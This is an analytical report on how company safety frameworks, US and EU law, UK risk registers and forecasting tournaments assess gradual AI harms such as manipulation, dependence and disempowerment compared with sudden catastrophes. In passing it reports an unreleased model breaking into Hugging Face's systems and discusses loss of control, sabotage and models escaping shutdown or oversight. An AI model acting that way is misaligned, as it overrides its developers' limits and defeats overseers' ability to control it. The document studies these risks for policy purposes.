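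Needing solutions at a societal level isn't a good reason for dropping a risk. Pandemics need them too, and OpenAI's guidelines for a model with Critical biological capability include contributing to pandemic preparedness, yet the company still tests its models for that capability. The argument about severity is stronger, because it is hard to show that persuasion alone would kill thousands of people, and there is no agreed estimate of the financial damage from a manipulated election. But a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests could presumably convince some of them to do terrible things, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it ruled that out.

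In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but denies that this "get[s] OpenAI off the hook". He asked OpenAI's o3 model about the company's argument. Its answer described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the recommendation is sensible.

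Because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, no level of persuasive ability triggers the framework's safeguards before release. Rules about campaigning can be enforced against a customer who uses a model to write propaganda, but they do little about a lonely person whose opinions change over two years of ordinary conversation, because nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI does study how its models affect emotional well-being, but that work is not part of the framework that can delay a release.

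### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

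OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On September 1, it judged the model against the existing Critical threshold in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for structured safety arguments, while a framework to "codify these practices" was still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release.

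So OpenAI's April 2025 criteria are still the latest. The August announcement gives little reason to expect the next version to cover gradual harm, because the changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. These changes could make it much harder for a model to escape, but they don't affect which kinds of harm OpenAI looks for.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

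In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The change can happen over many interactions, so a slow effect on each person can count.

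However, Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, so somebody must be using the model to manipulate people. Nobody does that in Tom Davidson's scenario, in which customers lose touch with reality because they prefer systems that flatter them. Growing dependence on good advice wouldn't count either.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no manipulation category. An October 2024 version mentioned the potential risks of highly persuasive models, but Anthropic thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. This reason differs from OpenAI's and could change more easily, since research could improve understanding of the capability. Version 3, from February 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI systems that automate or greatly accelerate research.

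The sabotage category is somewhat relevant to slow-moving risk because it concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Growing dependence makes sabotage more dangerous, which gives assessors a reason to pay attention to dependence. But the category still only addresses harm from sabotage. The policy has no threshold for harm from dependence alone, such as people forgetting how to run a hospital without AI.

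All three frameworks also depend on having a particular model to act on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found the same structure across the industry when it compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR notes that each policy is distinct, but the shared elements include conditions for halting a model's development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and timetables for testing before, during and after release. These measures suit a model that can help make a weapon, because withholding the model keeps that help from users. But if ten companies' models are together displacing office workers, halting one would mostly send its customers to the other nine.

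### California, New York and the single incident

Company frameworks were voluntary until governments began to require them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

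The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Slow, well-known hazards can meet the foreseeability requirement, but the single-incident requirement excludes most of them.

Suppose a model running without supervision steals $20 million from each of 100 companies over two years. The losses total $2 billion, twice the legal minimum of $1 billion, but each theft is far below that minimum. A court might treat the thefts as one incident if they were part of a coordinated campaign, but it would be very unlikely to if 100 unconnected criminals had each set up their own copy of the model.

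The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. This list does not include mass unemployment or the decline of people's ability to think for themselves. Removing the words "single incident" would therefore cover some repeated crimes and attacks but still exclude gradual disempowerment.

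New York's RAISE Act had no single-incident limit when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill concerned "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Without that limit, the 100 thefts might have counted together. But the harm still had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, so the bill did not cover slow social harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, a change that would add the single-incident limit.

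Even when a law covers a risk, the public may not see an assessment of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI in a complaint of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The complaint was an accusation, not a ruling, but loss of control is one of the few risks that California's law plainly covers.

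### How OpenAI turned the laws into a framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework uses a much lower minimum for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework and repeats California's limit almost word for word.

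| Rules | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Must a single incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Yes, in the only figures it gives |

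In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that systemic risk "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that pass the single-incident figures. This wording leaves the definition open, so a slower-moving risk could in principle qualify. In practice, the company applies the definition to four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

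OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. This doesn't cover gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, in which people could lose control of their economy and government even if every model obeyed its operator perfectly. No test of whether a model accepts shutdown would detect this loss of control.

OpenAI again covers manipulation because European rules require it, but in a weaker form than the other three risks. For weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines three tiers of model capability for each risk. For manipulation, it has no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that many manipulation risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through tests before release.

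This argument has some merit. A test that lasts a few weeks can't show how two years of daily conversation will change somebody's beliefs, so evidence on slow manipulation will have to come largely from real use. Monitoring also works reasonably well against influence operations, which leave traces such as groups of accounts posting similar material. But OpenAI hasn't specified which changes in ordinary users it would measure or how large a change would make it act, so monitoring could run for years without leading to a decision.

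### What the European code requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply. Companies can choose not to sign the code, but they must then meet the Act's requirements another way.

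An appendix to the code separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Contributing characteristics make a risk more serious but are not required. One is high velocity, which means the harm could arrive too fast for countermeasures.

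A fast risk therefore gets more weight, but a slow one can make up for this with other characteristics. The code also gives more weight to a risk that compounds or sets off other risks, and to one that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Gradual disempowerment is slow but fits both of these descriptions. It also grows with a model's capabilities and number of users, which the code considers too. The code has no formula for weighing these characteristics against each other.

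The code treats four risks as systemic in every case, and they are the same four that appear in OpenAI's document. It also gives a longer list of examples that may be systemic, which includes risks to public mental health, to democratic processes and to economic security, and risks from concentration of power. Measure 2.1 of the code determines what happens to these. Take concentration of power. A developer has to:

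1. compile a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, drawing on the code's broad types of risk, evidence from outside research and from the model's use, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has told it;
2. analyse the nature and sources of each risk on that list;
3. decide, on the basis of this analysis, which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

If the developer decides that concentration of power is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep collecting evidence after release. It must also set criteria for what is acceptable, and must not proceed with a model that fails them. If the developer decides that the risk isn't systemic, it has no further duty to analyse it.

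The easiest way for a developer to avoid assessing a slow-moving risk is to invoke the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. For example, a developer can argue that social media, older software and ordinary corporate mergers also concentrate power. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code call this requirement the "core component" of the legal definition, and want the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks that meet it. However, the code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle, and signatories accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. This is a reason to look beyond a model's current effects when a harm grows with adoption.

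Measurement would be less of a problem here than under OpenAI's criteria. A developer must define measurable tiers of model capability for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers aren't suitable. For example, a company could set a limit on the share of a government's decisions that depend on its model, without inventing a laboratory test for concentration of power.

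Developers have little incentive to add risks beyond the compulsory ones. Each addition creates work and might one day block a release, while leaving a risk out requires only a defensible explanation to the AI Office. OpenAI's public framework lists only the four compulsory risks. This is one company's public summary, but it is what one would expect when developers can choose their own obligations.

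OpenAI's treatment of manipulation also seems inconsistent with the code. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so the exception for unsuitable tiers doesn't apply and signatories must estimate its probability and severity. OpenAI's public document contains neither tiers nor an estimate. The AI Office receives each signatory's framework without redactions, so it may have seen more. If not, OpenAI falls short of the code's requirements on manipulation, the only category that comes close to covering gradual harm.

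### A broader list in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers far more risks. A national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published version 2.0 in September 2025. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and those that follow from its wider use. The last group includes slow social harms, such as disruption of employment and emotional dependence on human-like AI systems, as well as the classic sudden catastrophe of AI escaping human control.

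But China's framework is guidance, so a company can't breach it as it can breach SB 53. It doesn't specify a capability at which a developer must hold back a model. It names many risks without assigning anyone a precise duty, while California makes developers answer for a few closely defined ones. Neither requires a company to find out whether its users are becoming dependent on it.

### The case for a short list

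The drafters have good reasons for keeping the scope narrow. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes scarce specialists, and a company that had to report on thirty risks might do all thirty badly. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, and warned that the Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Duties that a giant company can manage could be excessive for many of the developers of those models.

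Responsibility is also easier to assign for single incidents than for gradual harms. Investigators can examine whether a model gave an attacker expert help. But if wages fell over a decade, nobody could say how much of the decline one model caused, and punishing its developer would seem arbitrary. A legislature that wants an enforceable law therefore has reason to focus on harms with an identifiable cause.

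Critics can accept all of this as grounds for giving slow-moving risks lower priority and still object to leaving them out entirely. Kasirzadeh's complaint about treating social harms as a separate subject applies here. If companies assess only sudden catastrophes, some other institution has to assess the slow ones, and these laws don't appoint one. The chairs who drafted the code saw a similar gap. In their statement on the final text, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan developments at the frontier of AI and consider what they meant for the office's work, and they recommended a foresight unit.

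EU law already requires some companies to assess diffuse harm. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year. These include foreseeable negative effects on public debate, elections and people's mental well-being. The law sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Civil society groups that reviewed the first published assessments in 2025 complained that the platforms gave too little data for outsiders to check their conclusions. A similar law for AI developers would probably have the same weakness unless it specified what they had to measure.

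## How does a risk score handle harm that builds up over time?

Risk assessors usually compare how serious risks are by multiplying each one's likelihood by its severity. If a £10 million warehouse has a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is £100,000, the average yearly loss per warehouse across many like it. A company can then compare the risk of fire with the risk of flood or burglary.

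Multiplying likelihood by severity works for a single event such as a fire. Even then, the score depends on the period assessed, because a 1 percent chance each year comes to nearly 10 percent over a decade. Gradual harm often has no single event whose likelihood can be estimated. If doctors who rely on AI lose a little of their diagnostic skill every year, the likelihood of some loss is close to 100 percent, and the severity depends on how many years the assessor counts.

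### Adding time to the calculation

For a sudden shock, the chance of at least one occurrence is

*P* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*).

*T* is the length of the assessment window, the period over which the assessor counts likelihood and harm. λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the shock happens at time *t* if it hasn't happened yet. The integral, ∫, adds up the hazard rate over the window. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which gives the chance that no shock occurs. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one shock. With a constant hazard rate of 0.02 a year, the total over ten years is 0.2 and the chance is about 18 percent, slightly below 20 percent because a decade with two shocks counts only once.

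For a slow harm, the accumulated loss is

*L* = ∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*rt*) *d*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *d*(*t*) is the cost per year at time *t*, and the d*t* at the end only means that the sum runs over very short slices of time. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly rate at which the assessor gives later losses less weight. If *r* is zero, a loss in year ten counts as much as one today, and the formula simply adds up the costs.

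Suppose a shock has a 2 percent chance each year of costing 100 units, where a unit might be £1 billion. A slow harm costs 0.5 units in the first year, and its yearly cost doubles every two years. The table gives the expected loss from each, with no discounting and counting only the first shock.

| Window | Shock | Slow harm | Slow harm, if growth stops after year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
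| 2 years | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 9.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 7 years | 13.1 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| 8 years | 14.8 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 years | 18.1 | 37.4 | 12.1 |

The shock is four times as large as the slow harm over one year, but about half as large over ten. The slow harm overtakes it in year eight. But if the slow harm stops growing after year four, the shock still ranks first at ten years. The last two columns are identical for the first four years, so an assessor in year four couldn't tell from the costs alone which one was coming. The ranking therefore depends on which window the assessor chooses and how they extend the trend.

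The estimate for the shock is also uncertain, because rare events leave few records. If the shock's yearly chance were 5 percent instead of 2, its expected loss over ten years would be 39 units, slightly more than that of even the fast-growing harm.

Real trends are also hard to extend, because a small difference in the assumed doubling time leads to a large difference in the forecast. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, reported tests by the government's AI Security Institute. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend. If the doubling continued for two years, the length would grow about 28-fold, compared with about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months. Over five years, it would grow about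 4,100-fold or 380-fold. Task length also doesn't measure damage, because a task that takes twice as long need not do twice the harm.

One cautious response is to assess risk over a short period. In 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* stopped at 2025, partly because the technology was moving quickly and experts lacked an agreed way to compare models. A short period avoids extrapolating too far, but it also makes shocks score higher relative to slow harms. Over two years, the shock in the table is more than three times as large as the slow harm.

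Rising cyber capability belongs partly in the first formula, because it can make an attack more likely each year. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 2 percent a year and doubles every two years. The chance of at least one attack within ten years is then about 78 percent. An assessor who used the first year's rate for the whole decade would estimate only 18 percent.

A minimum size per incident can remove the slow harm from the comparison. Suppose the assessor counts only incidents that cause a loss of at least 50 units. The shock still scores 18 over ten years. The slow harm scores zero, even if the assessor treats each year as a single incident, because it never causes a loss of more than 11.3 units in any of those years. Its annual loss would first pass the minimum in the fifteenth year, after people had already lost about 153 units. California's single-incident rule excludes harm made up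 of many small losses in the same way.

Scoring the total loss per year captures some of the harm that builds up. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* gives a financial risk the highest impact rating if it costs the university $10 million or more annually, so several smaller losses in one year can together reach that rating. A loss of $900,000 a year still gets the lowest rating, although it comes to $18 million over twenty years.

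### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

Many organisations don't have the numbers for these formulas, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, has a well-known one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives five bands of likelihood:

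- Band 1: below 0.2 percent
- Band 2: 0.2 to 1 percent
- Band 3: 1 to 5 percent
- Band 4: 5 to 25 percent
- Band 5: above 25 percent

Impact also has five bands, from minor to catastrophic, and each risk goes into one of the 25 cells.

Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. One reason is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. On the UK scale, for example, an event with a 26 percent chance and a certain harm would both score 5 for likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains that the top band starts so low because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. That is sensible for emergencies, but it means the score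 can't distinguish harm that is already happening from other risks in the top band.

The top impact band has no upper limit. In the 2023 register, it started at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in costs, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would therefore get the same score for deaths as one that killed 20 million.

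A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one severity band runs from £1 billion to £10 billion. A risk with a 5.5 percent chance of costing £1.1 billion has an expected loss of about £60 million, while one with a 4.5 percent chance of costing £9 billion has an expected loss of about £405 million. Both are in the same severity band, but the first is in a higher likelihood band on the UK scale, so it ranks higher even though the second has an expected loss nearly seven times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes a similar example from Cox, involving two hazards from leaking fuel.

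Some organisations multiply the likelihood and severity band numbers, which causes a further error if each band is several times larger than the one below. Likelihood bands in the UK register grow about fivefold at each step. If severity bands did the same, a risk in band 5 for likelihood and band 1 for severity would have about the same expected loss as a risk in band 3 for both. Multiplying scores the first risk 5 and the second 9. Adding the band numbers is the right way to combine such scales, and it gives both risks a score of 6.

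Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely hazards tend to do less damage. The project management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this situation is quite common and that a random ranking would do better in it.

Even a matrix with only two bands each for probability and loss can rate a risk above another that has a larger expected loss. Suppose the bands divide at a 50 percent chance and a loss of 50 units. A risk is "medium" if it falls in the upper band for just one of the two, and "low" if it falls in the lower band for both. A 65 percent chance of losing 10 units and a 10 percent chance of losing 65 units are both medium, with an expected loss of 6.5 units each. A 40 percent chance of losing 35 units is low, though its expected loss is 14 units.

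In any one year, a gradual harm is nearly certain and fairly small, while a sudden shock is unlikely and large. An organisation that puts both on one risk matrix is therefore using it in conditions close to those where Cox found that it performs worst.

Cox concludes that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, but doesn't call for everyone to abandon them. Matrices are quick, and people without statistical training can read them. Knowledge of their flaws has been slow to reach practitioners. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that demonstrated risk matrices and promoted them as best practice, despite known flaws such as range compression.

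### Scores that add detection or speed

Engineers who look for possible faults in cars or medical devices often add a third number for how hard a fault is to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis, they rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection, where 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault. They multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, so a fault that inspectors would miss gets more attention than an equally serious one they would catch.

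The detection score could raise the priority of a slow-moving risk, because small changes are easy to miss, but it could also lower the priority of a gray rhino, which is visible by definition. Suppose a gray rhino gets 8 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 128. A fault that is just as severe and less frequent, but harder to spot, might get 8, 4 and 5, which multiply to 160. Ranking the fault higher can be reasonable in a factory, because an inspector who finds a faulty part throws it away. But according to Wucker, Argentina's bankers had detected the debt problem and nobody acted. For gray rhinos, the detection score would have to measure whether detection leads to a remedy.

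Multiplying the scores also lets a good detection score offset a very bad severity score. Partly for this reason, American and German car-industry associations replaced the multiplication in 2019 with a table that gives severity the most weight.

Auditors and risk managers have tried adding speed instead. Interest in speed came largely from sudden crises, and Internal Auditor's *The velocity of risk* describes cases in which a disaster and a company's financial decline can happen almost simultaneously. The consultants Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide for a group of accounting and auditing associations, offer a scale for "speed of onset". They define it as the time between an event and the point at which the company first feels the effects:

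| Score | Time before the company feels the effects |
|---|---|
| 5 | Little or none |
| 4 | Days to a few weeks |
| 3 | A few months |
| 2 | Several months |
| 1 | A year or more |

Curtis and Carey offer the scale as a tool for planning a response, and it is useful for that. A company needs a rehearsed plan for a fire more than for a gradual shortage of skilled staff. But they also list speed among the criteria for ranking risks, where slow harm can be marked down twice, first because the assessment window is short and again because its speed score is low. If a company multiplied speed by likelihood and impact, two risks that both scored 12 on likelihood times impact could end up with 60 and 12. The lowest speed rating also covers both harm that takes thirteen months and harm that takes thirty years.

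Their separate vulnerability scale could offset some of this. It gives a 5 to an organisation with no scenario planning or contingency plans, which may well describe a hospital that has never considered how it would manage without its AI systems.

For prevention, lead time, meaning the time left before work on a remedy must start, would be a better third number than speed. Suppose one harm will arrive in ten years and its remedy takes nine, so work must start within one year. Another harm will arrive in two years, but its remedy takes three months, which leaves 21 months before work must start. Both get a 1 for speed of onset if people feel nothing before then, but the slower harm is more urgent because work on it must start sooner.

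### How the UK assesses acute and chronic risks

The UK government no longer puts chronic risks and discrete events on one scale. Its 2020 risk register included chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, but the government dropped them from its internal assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The Cabinet Office says the change was meant to make the register more useful to people who prepare for emergencies, by focusing it on discrete events that may need an emergency response.

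The government calls these events acute risks, and scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Assessors estimate the chance that it will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks. The UK government says it uses the shorter window because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Before 2023 the window was two years for every risk, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and contains 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios.

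Both official windows end before the slow harm in the worked example overtakes the shock. The government can still bring longer trends into the scores. In October 2025, a member of Parliament asked how the register accounted for climate tipping points. In *Climate Change*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) replied that reviewers consider whether long-term trends could change the likelihood and impact of the acute risks. By the 2026 edition, the department responsible for each risk had to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with acute events and make them worse.

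In the first formula, this lets a slow change raise the hazard rate. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, the likelihood score for a cyberattack should go up. But the change counts only within the window, and only if it affects an emergency on the list. A gradual loss of human influence that didn't end in an emergency would not change any score.

The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It defines them as longer-term challenges that erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. The document covers 26 of these risks but doesn't score their likelihood or impact, because the government considers the usual probability-based assessments less effective for risks of a "systemic and enduring nature". Officials instead gathered evidence on the present state of each risk, used workshops and existing scenarios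 to imagine how it might develop, and mapped its connections with other risks.

This approach has no fixed time window. The entries distinguish short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties without saying how many years either covers. In a suggested exercise, however, businesses and other organisations choose several chronic risks, write a scenario in which the risks combine, and work out the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond.

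"Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" is one of the 26 risks. According to the entry, AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media in the short term, and easier access to models could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties include how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. The government also warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue as fewer people work. This loss of revenue is close to the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states might stop needing their citizens, but the government treats it only as an economic effect.

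Leaving out the scores is honest, since officials have little basis for saying whether severe job losses are 20 or 60 percent likely. But an official dividing a budget between floods and the gradual effects of AI can't use the two documents to compare them, because they contain a score for the flood and only a few paragraphs about AI. Even rough ranges for five and twenty years would help, if the assessors explained how they extended the trends. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum at least asked its experts about several periods separately, the longest of which runs to 2036.

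The Cabinet Office wrote in the 2023 edition that AI's implications spanned both chronic and acute risks. In February 2026, another member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the current register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the technology department included such scenarios. He did not promise to include them in the next register. A system that escaped its operators' control and attacked a power grid would need an emergency response, so classing AI as chronic is a poor reason to leave that scenario out.

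The government has since begun to treat AI more like a source of emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) describes new work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than other major incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is within the register's window for malicious risks.

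### Discounting and permanent loss

Discounting both risks at 5 percent a year does not change their ranking at ten years in the worked example. The ten-year loss falls from 18 to about 14 units for the shock and from 37 to about 26 for the slow harm, which still overtakes the shock in year eight. The yearly loss from the slow harm grows by about 41 percent a year, so each later year adds more to the total even after the discount. The discount rate would have to reach about 26 percent for the shock to rank first at ten years.

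The discount rate matters far more over longer periods. The UK Treasury's standard rate for public projects has long been 3.5 percent for the first thirty years. At that rate, a loss thirty years from now counts for about a third of its size, and a loss a century away would count for about 3 percent if the rate never changed. The Treasury uses lower rates for more distant years, partly because uncertainty about the right rate grows with time.

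Economists commonly build the rate from two parts:

*r* = δ + η*g*.

The first part, δ (delta), covers impatience and sometimes the chance that a catastrophe will make the calculation irrelevant. In the second part, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. The Treasury's traditional figures are 1.5 percent for δ, 1 for η and 2 percent for *g*, which give a rate of 3.5 percent (1.5 + 1 × 2).

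The second part assumes that future people will be richer, so that a pound matters less to them. Some slow-moving AI risks could instead make most people poorer. If their consumption shrank by 2 percent a year, the same formula would give a rate of −0.5 percent, and their later losses would count for slightly more than present ones. An assessor who applied the standard rate to mass unemployment would therefore understate the harm.

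The discount rate affects the estimated size of permanent losses even more. In the worked example, suppose the slow harm stops growing after year ten but continues to cause a loss of 11.3 units every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later years add about 19 units if people can end the harm after three more years. If nobody can ever end it, they add about 137 units, more than five times the loss within the ten-year window. At a rate of 2 percent, a permanent harm adds about 463 units. With no discounting, the total is infinite, so the score is a poor guide to priorities because it ranks every permanent loss, however small, above every temporary one.

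A shock can also do permanent damage, such as destroying a country's democracy. In that case, the estimate of 100 units is far too low if it covers only repairs and lost production.

Waiting for evidence is also worse when a harm can't be reversed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a harm of 100 units is real. Preventing it now would take 10 units, and people will know for certain in five years whether it is real. If they could still reverse it then for 15 units, waiting would have an expected loss of 7.5 units, which is less than the 10 units needed to act now. If they couldn't reverse it, the expected loss from waiting would be 50 units. A risk matrix would put both cases in the same cell, because the likelihood and size of the harm are the same.

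## How do forecasters ask about gradual harm?

The calculations above need estimates of how likely a shock is and how fast a slow harm will grow. Because advanced AI has too short a history to supply them, many come from surveys and from forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future events and organisers later score their accuracy. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Scoring requires a deadline and a clear test of what happened. The forecast "people will depend too much on AI" has neither, so nobody could score it, and the forecaster could always claim to have been right.

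These requirements favour events over trends. "Will a cyberattack cut off electricity to a million people for a day before 2030?" has a deadline, and news reports would settle the answer. To ask about dependence on AI, the question writer must decide which people and tasks to count, how to measure their dependence and how much is too much. Forecasters routinely predict unemployment and inflation, which are trends with official statistics, so *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) goes a little far in arguing that the clear-cut questions in tournaments don't represent the messiness of real situations. The main obstacle is that many slow AI risks, including gradual disempowerment, have no agreed measure.

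Distant deadlines are also a problem, because a forecaster predicting 2100 will probably not live to see the score. Organisers can ask about next year instead, but a slow harm barely changes in a year. Someone who expects it to accelerate and someone who expects it to level off may therefore give almost the same forecast, and both may be right.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to forecast catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 participants worked through 59 questions.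 They first forecast alone, then debated in groups of only specialists or only superforecasters. Finally, the specialists and superforecasters debated each other and forecast again.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. On questions about distant dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The second method gives people some reason to take a question about 2100 seriously, but it also rewards guessing the consensus.

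The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12 percent. The figures for human extinction caused by AI were 0.38 and 3 percent. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is 800 million of the eight billion people alive. Counting deaths makes sense because people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree on the answer. But a harm that killed 100 million people a year for twenty years would kill two billion and never qualify, because no five-year period would contain more than 500 million of the deaths. The definition also leaves out mass unemployment, permanent dictatorship and the loss of human influence over governments, unless they later led to enough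 deaths within a five-year period. The 12 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI turns out very badly for people.

The institute used a similar definition in 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's questions to its newer expert panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population and is "directly caused by AI". The experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The word "directly" makes slow causes harder to count. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack sets off riots and wars in a society that AI has weakened for years. Forecasters could easily disagree about whether AI directly caused those deaths.

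Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the superforecasters' 2 percent and the experts' 12 percent for 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

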